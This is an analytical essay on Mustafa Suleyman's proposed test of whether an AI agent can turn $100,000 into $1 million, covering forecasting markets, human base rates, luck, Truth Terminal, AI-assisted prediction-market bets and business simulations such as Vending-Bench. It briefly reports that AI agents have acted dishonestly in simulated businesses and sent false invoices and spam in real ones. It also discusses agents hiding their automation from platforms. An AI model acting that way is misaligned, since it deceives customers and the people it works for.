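The deadline matters as much as the target. With six-week cycles, tenfold growth requires a return of about 190% per cycle over three months, 70% over six months or 30% over a year. People could reasonably call at least the first two periods "a few months". Without a deadline, the test requires very little skill. Hackaday (2023) joked that an Excel script that studied the performance of mutual funds could probably achieve the same growth, given enough time. At 7% a year, tenfold growth would take about 34 years. This objection applies to the January 2026 wording, which has no deadline, but not to the essay, which sets one.

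Suleyman also doesn't say whether the $100,000 has to cover the cost of running the AI, which can be large. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and a computer for 72 hours. Together they used about $2,800 of computing but spent only $360 on their businesses. At that rate, about $133 per agent per day, one agent would use some $24,000 of computing over 26 weeks, nearly a quarter of Suleyman's stake. The bill could be higher, because almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, or lower with a cheaper model. If a sponsor pays for the computing, the true investment is more than $100,000, and the shop's reported profit leaves out one of its main costs.

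It is also unclear how much human help the agent may have. In Suleyman's essay a human approves "various points", but the AI does all the work. Any real shop depends on other people's work, such as manufacturing and delivery, so a ban on all human labour would make the test impossible. It is harder to judge cases where a freelance designer comes up with a drying rack's wide feet, or an owner quietly rejects the agent's three worst product ideas. People can also help before the test starts. If a developer's first instruction tells the agent to sell a drying rack that doesn't tip over, the developer has already done the market research. The persona prompt raised a similar problem in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

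The last difference is the kind of business allowed. A retail shop has to buy goods and wait for them to arrive, but a business that sells software or translations doesn't. If such a business could earn 20% on its money every week, it would grow tenfold in about three months, while a retailer earning 20% every six weeks would take about a year and a half. The January 2026 wording allows any legal business, so it may be much easier to satisfy than the essay's, even if trading doesn't count.

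Loose wording has already led to a premature claim. In *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, Diamandis wrote that the test "is already being passed". But in the conversation Diamandis was retelling, Suleyman had said that agents didn't really work yet, so the claim could only be true of a much weaker test.

### How forecasters settled the rules

People who bet on whether an AI will pass need to agree on what counts as a pass. *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on Manifold, where users bet play money on future events, has a fairly complete set of rules. The table compares these rules with Suleyman's two main wordings of the test.

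| | Essay, July 2023 | Post, January 2026 | Manifold market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "Make $1 million" | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Net income of at least $1 million |
| Time allowed | A few months | Not stated | 12 months |
| Business | Retail web platform | Anything legal | Retail web platform |
| What humans may do | Approve, open the bank account, sign | Not stated | Work for the AI, and perform acts the law requires of humans |
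| Who decides | AI, with human approval at some points | Not stated | AI has the final decision |
| Computing costs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but net income normally excludes them |

Manifold's rule on human help is the most useful of these. The AI may hire a designer, but it has to decide whether the design is good enough to sell. It may also pay someone else to decide, or poll the public, as long as it approves the arrangement. The rule allows ordinary business relationships but not an owner who directs the business. It is also stricter than Suleyman's essay, which allows human approval, because a human who can refuse approval has the final say.

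The market also sets a stricter money requirement than the essay, but it allows a year instead of six months. With six-week cycles, making $1 million in net income in that time takes a return of about 32% a cycle, less than half of what the essay's target requires. The test is still not easy, because that return corresponds to a net margin of about 24%, more than twice the average in Youderian's survey.

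A pass also needed a credible public report by August 2026, though a company's own blog post could be enough. In April 2025 the market probability of a pass was 15%. A pass by August 2026 looks very unlikely, because the agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial, which came out in September 2026, had no revenue, and all fifteen businesses on Andon Labs' public list show a loss.

A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, required an AI to start with no more than $100 and earn more than $10,000 before 2026, without trading or gambling. The AI also had to work from an instruction as vague as "go and earn money", which prevents a developer from supplying the business idea. An attempt costs less than one starting with $100,000, but the AI has to grow its money a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The market's estimated probability of success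 was 11% in December 2025.

The longest-running forecast opened in April 2024 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates. *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) quotes the essay's instruction in full and asks whether an AI will carry it out before 1 January 2030.

| Date | Forecast | Chance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus, by the end of 2029 | 16.3% | 57 |
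| April 2025 | Manifold, by August 2026 | 15% | 11 |
| Mid-2025 | Metaculus, by the end of 2029 | 17.8% | 58 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, by the end of 2029 | 13% | 64 |

The Metaculus forecast barely moved in a year, but the forecasters disagreed widely. The range around the central figure was 3% to 30% in October 2024 and 8% to 61% by mid-2025. People who expect the same progress in AI could give very different answers if some count revenue and others count profit.

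The Manifold figure deserves less weight. In spring 2025, its traders gave a pass by August 2026 almost as high a chance as Metaculus users gave a pass by the end of 2029, more than three years later. Eleven people betting play money can easily produce a price like that. The Metaculus forecast draws on more people, but its November 2025 figure predates the AI models of 2026. It also made a pass look much less likely than Suleyman did three months later, when he predicted that models would pass before the end of 2026.

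## Does it matter that most people would fail?

The forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold cover an AI's chances of passing, but not a person's. Critics compared AI with people as soon as they heard about the modern Turing test in 2023. Hackaday wrote that by Suleyman's measure, "most of us aren't intelligent, either". A commenter on Slashdot said that almost nobody can turn $100,000 into $1 million without existing wealth, criminal connections or luck. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the ‘New Turing Test’* ridiculed the idea that the people who are best at making money must be the smartest.

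If almost everyone would fail the test, it may be too hard to mark human-level ability, because an AI could match a typical person in every way and still fail. Gizmodo's separate objection, that making money is not the same as being intelligent, would apply even if the test were easy. Suleyman also doesn't say how people would do with the same money and the same few months, so nobody can tell whether an AI's result is better or worse than a person's.

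### How many people would fail?

Nobody has given a random group of adults $100,000 and six months to open a web shop, so the base rate has to come from existing businesses. The base rate is how often people or firms in a comparable position achieve the same result.

The book's version of the test takes place on Amazon, which reports that more than 75,000 independent sellers had over $1 million in sales in 2025, 36% more than the year before. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon New Seller Numbers Hit Decade Low in 2025* gives a higher estimate of over 100,000, out of 1.65 million active sellers worldwide, so about 5% or 6% of sellers reach $1 million in sales. The share could be larger, because Amazon doesn't say whether its count covers every country. Modern Retail (2026) reports 500,000 active sellers on the American site in March 2026. If all the million-dollar sellers were there, they would make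 up 15% to 20% of sellers on that site.

Even 5% is far too high an estimate of how many would pass. A seller counts as active only if a customer has left feedback in the past year, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Least Competitive Marketplace Is Now Everywhere*, so shops that sold almost nothing aren't counted. The figures also measure sales, not profit. At the 11% average margin in Youderian's survey, a shop with $1 million in sales keeps about $110,000, and it would need about $9 million in sales to make $1 million in profit. More than 60% of the top 10,000 sellers started before 2019, so most of them have also had years to grow.

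New sellers are in a position closer to the AI's. According to Marketplace Pulse, 165,000 sellers listed their first product on Amazon's American site in 2025. Amazon says new sellers had more than $18 billion in sales that year, or about $109,000 each if both figures cover the same sellers. At an 11% margin, that would be a profit of about $12,000. Most new sellers probably started with much less than $100,000, so they might have done better with Suleyman's stake.

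Amazon also reports that over 11,000 American sellers increased their sales more than tenfold in 2025. Growth on that scale does happen, but Amazon doesn't say how much these sellers were selling before, so the count could include shops that grew from $500 to $6,000.

An AI running a shop alone also resembles a business without employees. The United States had 30.4 million of these in 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2025), and their average receipts were about $59,000. In 2022, only 963 such businesses, or about one in 31,000, took in more than $5 million, according to the Bureau's *Census Bureau Statistics Shed Light on Self-Employment by Sector and State* (2025). Most of those were in finance, and just 25 were retailers.

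Most new businesses at least survive their first year. The table combines figures from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics and Britain's Office for National Statistics with a newer American figure that Axios (2025) reported.

| Businesses | Open after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, opened 2013, all private | 79.6% | 50.6% | 34.7% |
| US, opened 2013, retail | 84.2% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
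| US, opened in the year to March 2019 | Not reported | 51.6% | Not reported |
| UK, opened 2019 | Not reported | 38.4% | Not reported |

An agent that only kept its shop open for six months would have done nothing unusual, but fast growth is much rarer. Among British businesses with at least ten employees, the Office for National Statistics found that only 4.9% increased their staff by an average of more than 20% a year between 2021 and 2024. Growth of 20% a year comes to 73% over three years. Suleyman's test requires 900% in a few months, although it measures money and not staff.

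### What people do with a grant

Business statistics can't show how much the starting money itself matters, because people who have $100,000 to invest differ in other ways from people who don't. Economists avoid this problem by giving money to randomly chosen people.

*Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2008) followed 408 tiny businesses in Sri Lanka for two years. About half were shops, typically small groceries, and the rest did work such as sewing clothes, making lace or repairing bicycles. When they joined, the owners had no paid employees and had invested no more than about $1,000, excluding land and buildings. The researchers held a lottery in which 228 owners won about $100 or $200. Half received cash, and half received equipment or stock of their choice. The smaller prize was worth about three months' profit to the median business.

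Every three months, the researchers asked the owners about their profits. Some winners had started working longer hours, so the researchers subtracted the estimated value of the owner's time. After this adjustment, the extra capital earned between 4.6% and 5.3% a month, several times what a bank would have charged for a loan. Returns were higher for more able owners. In businesses owned by women, they found no positive return.

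An owner who earned 5% a month and reinvested everything would need about 47 months for tenfold growth. The real owners' extra profit was 5.5% of the grant per month in the first year and 4.9% in the second, whereas full reinvestment would have raised it by about 80% within a year. They probably spent most of the extra money on their households, understandably, since the median business made about $30 a month. An AI would have an advantage because it has no household to support and could reinvest everything.

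The grants still brought some owners a modest, lasting benefit. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff's *One-time Transfers of Cash or Capital Have Long-Lasting Effects on Microenterprises* reports that five years later, men's businesses that had won a grant were 10 percentage points more likely to have survived than those that hadn't, and were making $8 to $12 a month more.

Some very small businesses do better. De Mel and colleagues cite an experiment in Mexico in which firms with less than $900 of capital earned 250% to 360% a year on extra money. If those are simple annual rates, a business could grow tenfold in nine to twelve months, provided its returns stayed that high as it grew. Other Mexican data suggest that returns fall as businesses grow. Firms with less than $200 invested earned about 15% a month, but above $500 the return was between 40% and 60% a year.

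A later experiment in Nigeria used grants much closer to Suleyman's stake. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) studied a national business plan competition with almost 24,000 applicants. After two rounds of scoring and a four-day training course, organisers chose 729 winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists. The winners got about $50,000 each in four instalments, and the other 1,112 were the control group.

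Three years after applying, winners who had wanted to start a new business were much more likely to be running one, and 34% had a firm with at least ten workers, compared with 11% of the control group. In the second and third years, the winners' average monthly profit was only 20,000 to 69,000 naira higher than the control group's (roughly $130 to $440 at the exchange rate when the competition began), a monthly gain of less than 1% of the average grant. After three years, their businesses had about $22,000 to $27,000 more capital than the control group's, around half of what the winners had received.

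These owners were not trying to pass Suleyman's test. They had to hire workers to get their later instalments, and they had no reason to take big risks for a tenfold gain. The profit estimates are also imprecise because a few businesses did far better than the rest, and an average doesn't show how well the best ones did. But the owners had promising plans and were selected from a large field, and the typical winner still came nowhere near tenfold growth in three years. It seems safe to say that well over 95% of ordinary adults would fail the modern Turing test.

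### Is it a test of intelligence?

Suleyman's answer to Gizmodo is that he isn't testing intelligence "as such", which is a good answer to the charge that he equates wealth with intelligence. But he invited the misunderstanding by opening his essay with the question of how we can know whether a machine is truly "intelligent", and by naming his proposal after the best-known test of machine intelligence.

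Gizmodo is right that profit would be a poor measure of intelligence, because it depends on the market, the trade and the owner's circumstances as well as on ability. In Sri Lanka, men and women received the same grants and only the men's businesses earned a return on them, but that doesn't show that the women were less intelligent. The modern Turing test partly answers the commenter who said that success takes existing wealth, because it gives the AI its starting money, but it doesn't remove the other influences on profit.

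Gizmodo also asks whether the AI's product would be any good, or would help anyone. The test measures only whether an AI can get something done, so an AI could pass by selling a million dollars' worth of useless gadgets through clever advertising.

### Sufficient and necessary tests

A test is sufficient for an ability if everyone who passes has it, and necessary if everyone who has it passes. Running a marathon in under three hours is a sufficient test of fitness. It isn't a necessary one, since plenty of fit people couldn't do it, but that isn't considered a flaw in the test.

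If most people would fail the modern Turing test, an AI clearly doesn't need to pass it to have human-level ability, but a pass could still show that the AI is very capable. Turing likewise said that a machine might fail his own test and still think. Suleyman's critics are therefore wrong if they mean that a pass would be no evidence of ability.

The fact that most people would fail is a stronger reason to discount an AI's failure than its success. Suppose that an AI as good at running a shop as a skilled human owner would pass 2% of the time, and that a much weaker AI would pass by luck 0.1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how passing a hard test can be much stronger evidence than failing it. Someone who initially thinks an AI is equally likely to be skilled or weak should be about 95% confident that it is skilled if it passes, because a skilled AI is 20 times as likely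 to pass. If it fails, they should still be 49.5% confident, because skilled AIs fail 98% of the time too. Even ten failures in a row, which could cost $1 million, would lower their confidence only to about 45%.

Skilled people often fail too. Hackaday points out that founders who have made a million dollars often sell their company and start another one that fails. If one failed business doesn't prove that a successful founder has lost their ability, it doesn't prove that an AI lacks ability either.

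A lower target would make failures more informative. If a skilled AI reached it half the time and a weak one 5% of the time, a single failure would reduce the same person's confidence that the AI is skilled from 50% to about 34%.

The difficulty also matters because Suleyman wants a pass on the test to serve as a warning about job losses. An AI can replace someone who answers customers' emails or writes product descriptions if it does that job well enough and cheaply enough, even if it can't outperform nearly every entrepreneur. Most people in those jobs would fail the modern Turing test, so an AI that also fails could already be replacing them, in which case the warning would come too late.

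### The comparison with mathematics

Researchers often test AI on mathematics problems that most adults can't solve, and few people call these tests unfair. Most of us would say an AI is good at mathematics if it solves problems that only specialists can solve. A business test that only exceptional founders could pass might seem just as reasonable.

The comparison shows that a test can be useful even if most people fail it. But a mathematics test, unlike Suleyman's, usually has many questions, so an AI that can't solve them all still gets a score, and researchers can see it improve from 10% to 40%. They can also see how many of the same questions specialists solve. With the modern Turing test, nobody knows how often even an excellent shop owner would succeed. If the owner would succeed one time in three, an AI that fails five times is probably worse than the owner, but if the owner would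 succeed only one time in a hundred, an equally good AI would probably fail five times in a row too.

### A person or a firm?

One could also reply that the AI should be compared with a company rather than an individual. In his essay, Suleyman imagines an AI that can do "everything that a company can do". An AI can work through the night and run in many copies, so one copy could answer customers while another negotiates with the factory and a third adjusts the adverts. A person would need a few employees to do all of that at once.

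This is a fair point about what the AI can do, but it doesn't make the test easier. Most of the base rates above already describe firms, and very few firms grow close to tenfold in half a year. Extra copies of an AI would also speed up only the office work, and the drying racks would still take just as long to cross the ocean.

Whether the AI should be compared with a person or a firm depends on what the two sides should have in common. If they should be able to do the same amount of work, the AI should compete with a fully staffed company. If they should start with the same money, it should compete with one person or a very small team, because 20 employees on $50,000 a year would use up the $100,000 in about five weeks. The second comparison is closer to Suleyman's test, which fixes the starting money but doesn't specify the number of staff. It would also show the AI's main economic advantage,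 that it might do the work of several employees without their salaries.

### What a human comparison group would add

None of these replies answers the objection that the test doesn't compare the AI with people. Running the test on a group of people with the same stake, tools, rules and time would fix this. Suppose 20 experienced sellers each get $100,000 and six months. If the median seller ends up with $90,000 and the AI with $180,000, the AI has failed Suleyman's test but ended up with twice as much money as a typical expert. If the AI and five of the sellers all reach $1 million, the AI has passed, but an unusually good market may explain much of its success.

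The choice of people would determine what the comparison means. Beating randomly chosen adults would show that an AI is better than someone with no experience, which is a low bar for a business. Beating experienced sellers would be far more impressive, and better evidence of whether a company might hire the AI instead. The Nigerian competition falls in between, since its semi-finalists had good plans but many had never run a business.

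A fair comparison would also have to count labour costs on both sides. A shop owner who makes $20,000 in six months of full-time work may have earned less than an employee would. When de Mel and colleagues used their higher estimate of the value of an owner's time, about a third of owners' reported profits turned into losses. The equivalent cost for an AI is computing. A trial that charged the AI for computing but let people work for free, or the other way round, could easily produce the wrong winner.

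Giving 20 people $100,000 each would put $2 million at risk, which is a lot for a research project but much less than the $34 million that went to the randomly chosen winners in Nigeria. Smaller stakes would be cheaper, but the results could be misleading because, as McKenzie points out, the first few dollars put into a business can earn a high return even if the business would never grow large. A person or an AI that doubles $300 in a month may not know how to use $100,000.

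## Could an AI pass without being good at business?

A human comparison group would show whether an AI did better than people, but a single good result could still be luck. Under Suleyman's January 2026 wording, an agent only has to turn $100,000 into $1 million legally, so it could pass by gambling the whole stake at a casino and winning.

### The gambler's chance

Suppose an agent plays only fair games, in which the average gain from every bet is zero. It never bets more than it needs to reach $1 million, and it stops when it has either $1 million or nothing. However it bets, the average amount it finishes with is the $100,000 it started with. If *p* is its chance of reaching $1 million, then

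*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $100,000

so *p* is one in ten. An agent with no skill at all would pass 10% of the time.

Casinos don't offer fair games. On an American roulette wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red, so a bet on red wins 47.4% of the time and loses an average of 5.3 cents per dollar. The agent takes this average loss on every dollar it bets, so it does best with a few large bets. On each spin, it should bet everything it has on red or, if it needs less than that to reach $1 million, only the amount it needs.

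| Money the agent has | Bet on red | If it wins | If it loses | Chance of reaching $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 | 8.2% |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 17.3% |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $0 | 36.5% |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | $600,000 | 77.1% |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $1 million | $200,000 | 56.5% |

The last column comes from writing each row as an equation and solving all five together. From $600,000, for example, the agent has a 47.4% chance of reaching $1 million on the next spin. Otherwise it falls back to $200,000, where its chance of eventually reaching $1 million is 17.3%. The attempt takes about two spins on average. If the agent bet $10,000 at a time instead, it would play nearly 200 spins on average, and its chance of reaching $1 million would fall to about one in 20,000.

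If a casino refused a $400,000 bet, an agent could find similar gambles in the financial markets. Stock options, for example, can multiply in value or expire worthless.

### Many attempts, one announcement

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is about 52% for 7 attempts and 90% for 22. Roulette's odds are slightly worse, so 22 attempts would produce at least one pass about 85% of the time. The stakes would total $2.2 million, but winnings would recover most of that on average, leaving an expected loss of about $400,000. A large AI company could easily afford that for the publicity.

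The attempts needn't come from one company. If 22 hobbyists who don't know each other each let an agent gamble, at least one will probably have a success to write about, and may sincerely believe the agent is skilled. The others have little reason to publish anything.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, is unusually open about this kind of selection. It interviewed two students for its news site who had made 100 times their initial investment on its weather markets. The interviewer, who is paid to encourage people to trade, tells readers that most of them probably aren't cut out to trade full time, and adds, "That's why I haven't interviewed you." The two students may well have been skilled, since they had interned at top trading firms. But readers can't tell how many people with the same background tried the same thing and lost.

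The timing of a report also matters. A Wall Street Journal article in The Currency on why almost everyone loses on prediction markets describes a former restaurant cook who took out a loan and started betting on Kalshi. He turned about $2,000 into nearly $8,000 by betting on snowfall in Detroit, then turned that into $41,000 by betting on sports, with a strategy he had developed with the help of AI. His money had grown about twentyfold, twice the growth Suleyman asks for. A report written at that point would have made the AI look impressive, whether or not he went on to lose the money.

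### How much one pass proves

Suppose a skilled agent passes half the time and a gambler passes one time in ten. A pass is then five times as likely from a skilled agent as from a gambler, so it multiplies the odds that it came from a skilled agent by five. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. If only one in 20 of the agents attempting the test is skilled, the odds start at 1 to 19. After one pass, they are 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%, so the agent is still probably a gambler.

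Three passes in three independent attempts multiply the odds that the agent is skilled by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, so the same person should then be about 87% confident that it is. This only works if the attempts are independent, and three shops that sell the same product during the same craze are closer to one attempt than to three.

The weak AI in the earlier example was running a shop and had a 0.1% chance of passing by luck. If an AI is free to gamble, that chance rises to 10%, so a pass is much weaker evidence that it is good at business.

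Selective reporting weakens the evidence even more. If a company makes 22 attempts and announces only that an agent has passed, it would have a pass to announce 90% of the time if its agents were gamblers, and almost always if they were skilled. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.1, so the announcement is almost no evidence of skill. Developers could prevent this by announcing every attempt before it starts, as medical researchers register trials before they know the results.

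### What a retail rule changes

Suleyman's 2023 essay and book require the AI to use a retail platform, which excludes roulette and stock options. This makes a lucky pass less likely because an unskilled seller probably loses money on average. If unskilled agents finished with an average of $60,000, at most 6% of them could finish with $1 million, because a larger share would raise the average above $60,000 even if all the others finished with nothing. Even a lucky agent would have to get its goods made and delivered, so a pass would show at least that ability.

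Luck matters because nobody can reliably predict which products will be hits. Two agents might order equally good drying racks, but a popular video might happen to feature only one agent's rack. Amazon counted more than 11,000 American sellers whose sales grew over tenfold in 2025, but that count doesn't distinguish sellers who had a better plan than their competitors from those who had better luck.

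The target and the deadline also encourage an agent to take risks. A shop with average margins would need more than two years to turn $100,000 into $1 million, so an agent with only a few months needs exceptional margins or a hit product. Since the test is pass or fail, an agent that cared only about passing might spend the whole $100,000 on one fashionable gadget, whereas a sensible owner would try five products in small batches. It could even use the shop to speculate, by filling a warehouse with collectible cards and waiting for the price to rise.

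### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, is the case people most often call a pass. In *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, Diamandis writes that its crypto wallet grew from $50,000 to over $1 million and that this proved an AI could do what Suleyman asked.

Helm reported in The Information that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, built Truth Terminal as an experiment. Lazar (2024) writes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* that Ayrey further trained Llama 70B, a language model anyone can download, on his conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The account began posting crude jokes and philosophical musings in June 2024, and promoted a mock religion called the Goatse Gospel.

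On 9 July 2024 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in Bitcoin to a wallet address that the account had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. DL News quotes him as calling the money a "no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to the bot and to Ayrey, who had set up the wallet, so he wasn't investing in a business.

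That autumn, somebody other than Ayrey or the bot created GOAT, a cryptocurrency inspired by the Goatse Gospel. GOAT is a memecoin, a coin based on a joke, with no business behind it. Fortune (2024) describes memecoins as a form of social gambling. A user on X asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address so that people could send it coins, and it gave one. The bot ended up with about 1.93 million GOAT coins and endorsed GOAT to its followers. On 20 October the price reached 52 cents, which made the bot's coins worth just over $1 million. Within five days the price had risen as high as 85 cents, which made them worth about $1.6 million.

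When the bot's coins were worth about $300,000, the blog Am I Stronger Yet? pointed out that people had sent them to the bot for free, so they weren't profits on Andreessen's $50,000. Diamandis's description of a wallet growing from $50,000 to $1 million is therefore misleading.

The blog also argues that the total value of a cryptocurrency is often close to fiction. If someone issues 150 million coins and sells one more to a friend for a dollar, the 150 million are worth $150 million on paper, but nobody would pay that for them. This is a good reason to ignore GOAT's total value, which was almost $900 million at 85 cents a coin, but a weaker objection to the bot's own million, because the bot held only about 0.2% of the coins. Lazar thought it could probably have sold them for a good part of their listed value. But Ayrey had not cashed them in. IQ.wiki quotes him as saying that he managed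 the wallet himself and would leave its holdings alone until he had a transparent way to govern them.

The strongest point in Truth Terminal's favour is that it was good at getting attention, which is part of marketing. But it couldn't create or trade coins, and it is hard to say how much of the attention was its own doing. According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey stressed that the bot writes its posts without his intervention. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says he selects among branches of the model's output and steers it towards novelty. Both can be true if the model writes every word and Ayrey decides which words the public sees. Lazar adds that Ayrey removed racist posts and chose which messages the bot replied to. Ayrey's involvement therefore went well beyond approving a purchase or signing a contract.

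The bot also needed help with routine office work. According to Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*, it needed Ayrey's login codes to register a web address for GOAT, and a person had to fix a technical problem with the company that sells the addresses. Before anyone fixed it, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from visitors.

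Buyers also seem to have paid partly for the novelty of an AI with a coin. Lazar reports that the coin's price plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that the bot was really a human. A hundredth bot with its own coin would presumably get far less attention.

### From $35 to $1.9 million

A series of bets on Kalshi comes much closer to a pass under the January 2026 wording. Preseen is a start-up that builds AI forecasters, programs that research a question about the future and estimate how likely each outcome is. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by one of Preseen's founders that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and describes this as a 100,000-fold gain. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, by Preseen investor Aditya Agarwal (2026), gives the final sum as roughly $1.9 million and says that co-founder Theo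 Summer made it before Preseen was a company. That is a gain of about 54,000-fold, just over half of the 100,000-fold figure, and it means his money doubled about once every two weeks.

A gambler playing fair games would turn $35 into $1.9 million about once in 54,000 attempts. If about 38,000 people tried, there would be an even chance that at least one of them would succeed. So many people use prediction markets that we can't rule out luck from Summer's winnings alone, especially since we heard about him only because he won.

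Preseen's results in forecasting tournaments are better evidence of skill, because they don't depend on the bets. Agarwal has money in the company, but other people keep the scores he cites. Preseen's bot came first out of 164 in an autumn 2025 tournament run by Metaculus, the forecasting website, and third out of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where it competed against people. It then won a tournament on financial questions, becoming the first bot to win a Metaculus tournament against humans.

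One good tournament can also be luck. Astral Codex Ten notes that a Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, and that Preseen's bot had dropped to 40th place partway through the summer cup. Longer tournaments are more reliable. The series that Preseen won in autumn 2025 had 297 questions and 173 bots the following spring. Skill probably explains much of Summer's gain, given several high places in different competitions, but it is less clear how much of that skill was the AI's. Astral Codex Ten credits the AI with making the money, while Agarwal credits Summer.

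Astral Codex Ten also asked whether Summer could multiply his money by 100,000 again, which would give him $200 billion. Summer said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people's AIs were starting to compete for the rest. A bettor can put only a few thousand dollars into a typical mispriced market before the price corrects. An AI's advantage is that it can search hundreds of markets a week for small opportunities that a person would need hours to find.

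This limit might not prevent an AI from passing. An agent needs to gain $900,000 to pass, and Summer took about twice that out of Kalshi. With Summer's skill and a larger stake, an agent might have turned $100,000 into $1 million in those seven months without a product, a supplier or a customer. It would have passed the January 2026 version of the test by forecasting well, but we would still not know whether it could run a business.

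Neither case satisfies the original wording, as the table shows.

| | Essay, July 2023 | Truth Terminal | Summer's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 investment | $50,000 grant, unconnected with the gain | $35 |
| Result | $1 million | Gifts worth over $1 million on paper | About $1.9 million |
| Time | A few months | Just over three months from the grant | Seven months |
| Business | Products on a retail platform | None | Bets on future events |
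| Who did the work | AI, with human approval and signatures | AI wrote the posts, Ayrey selected among them and held the wallet | AI made forecasts, but Summer's own part is unclear |

### What "legally" excludes

The ban on theft and fraud is useful, because AI agents have behaved dishonestly in simulated businesses and have sent false invoices and spam in real ones. But the word "legally" still allows gambling and trading where they are legal, and it allows the agent to sell things that benefit no one. It also allows some spam. American law permits unsolicited marketing emails if they are honest about the sender and the contents and let people opt out, so an agent could legally send millions of them.

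An AI could also pass legally through hype. Am I Stronger Yet? warns that AI success stories often depend on novelty rather than quality. A shop that truthfully advertised itself as the first one run by an AI might sell a million dollars' worth of mugs to curious people. The AI would pass even under the essay's wording, but the next AI to sell mugs would probably struggle.

It can also take a long time to find out whether a business was legal. Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online, and its founder, Matthew Gallagher, calls it the "fastest growing company in history". According to Drug Discovery and Development, he built it with ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools, and two outside companies handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. In February 2026 the FDA, the American drug regulator, sent Medvi a warning letter for misbranding its drugs.

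According to Moneywise, Gallagher replied that the website in the letter belonged to an affiliate marketer who had used the company's name without permission. Moneywise also reports allegations that more than 800 Facebook accounts in the names of fake doctors had advertised Medvi's drugs. The Nation criticises the company for using AI to make before-and-after weight-loss pictures of customers who didn't exist.

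Medvi wasn't an attempt at the modern Turing test, since Gallagher ran it himself. But an agent could use the same methods and reach $1 million long before a regulator or court decided whether its adverts were legal. A warning letter isn't a conviction, so whoever judges the test would have to decide whether to count the sales in the meantime. Waiting several months before declaring a pass would help by giving customers time to complain and ask for refunds.

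The law also holds people responsible for what their software does. According to Protos, Ayrey has to obey the rules on truthful advertising and on promoting investments because he owns Truth Terminal's assets. A developer whose agent lied to customers could face legal consequences, which gives developers a good reason to supervise their agents more closely than Suleyman's test intends.

An agent that hides from Amazon that it is automated violates its agreement with the company but may not have committed a crime. Suleyman doesn't say whether an agent that made the money this way would pass.

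### Rules that exclude gambling and theft

The Manifold market on whether an AI could turn $100 into more than $10,000 has rules against several of these shortcuts. It excludes trading and any activity in which someone could easily deploy many agents and have a few of them earn a lot by chance. One user asked whether it would count if 100 AIs placed sports bets and one of them won $10,000. The reply was that it would not, because even agents acting at random could succeed if there were enough of them. In fair games, each AI would have about a 1% chance of turning $100 into $10,000, so 100 AIs staking only $10,000 in total would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

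Stealing the money by hacking wouldn't count either, because the money had to come from "a voluntary transaction, earning and not stealing". The AI could use a pseudonym, but somebody had to confirm that it was an AI. It could also hire people and have a human sign contracts.

These rules would exclude Summer's bets and probably Truth Terminal's coins, which people gave to the bot voluntarily but which it didn't clearly earn. Fraud is harder to exclude. A customer who believes a false advert pays willingly, so a dishonest developer could argue that the transaction was voluntary.

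The rule against random success is also difficult to apply to shops. If 100 agents each put a different slogan on a T-shirt and one slogan becomes popular, that looks much like 100 sports bets. Excluding such cases would rule out a lot of ordinary retail, but allowing them would let agents pass by luck. The ban on trading, by contrast, excludes skilled traders as well as lucky ones.

Repeating the test would reduce the effect of luck in any kind of business. Requiring three passes in three attempts would be too strict, since a skilled agent that passes half the time would do so only one time in eight. If a developer instead had to announce six independent attempts in advance and pass at least three, the skilled agent would succeed about 66% of the time and the gambler only 1.6%. The six attempts would require $600,000 in starting money.

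## How well do AI agents run a simulated business?

A simulated business runs in software, with no real money changing hands, and is far cheaper to repeat than Suleyman's test. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a computing cost of $810 for one simulated year with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so six attempts would cost less than $5,000. Researchers can also start every model from the same position, and no real customers are harmed if an agent cheats.

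The simulation in that post is Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent runs a vending machine. Andon Labs, the AI testing company behind Make Me a Million-Bench, released the first version in February 2025. In *Vending-Bench*, the company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), chose a business in which each task is simple to find out whether an agent could keep doing simple tasks well for months. Most runs took five to ten hours.

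### A year with one vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine on a street in San Francisco. It has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

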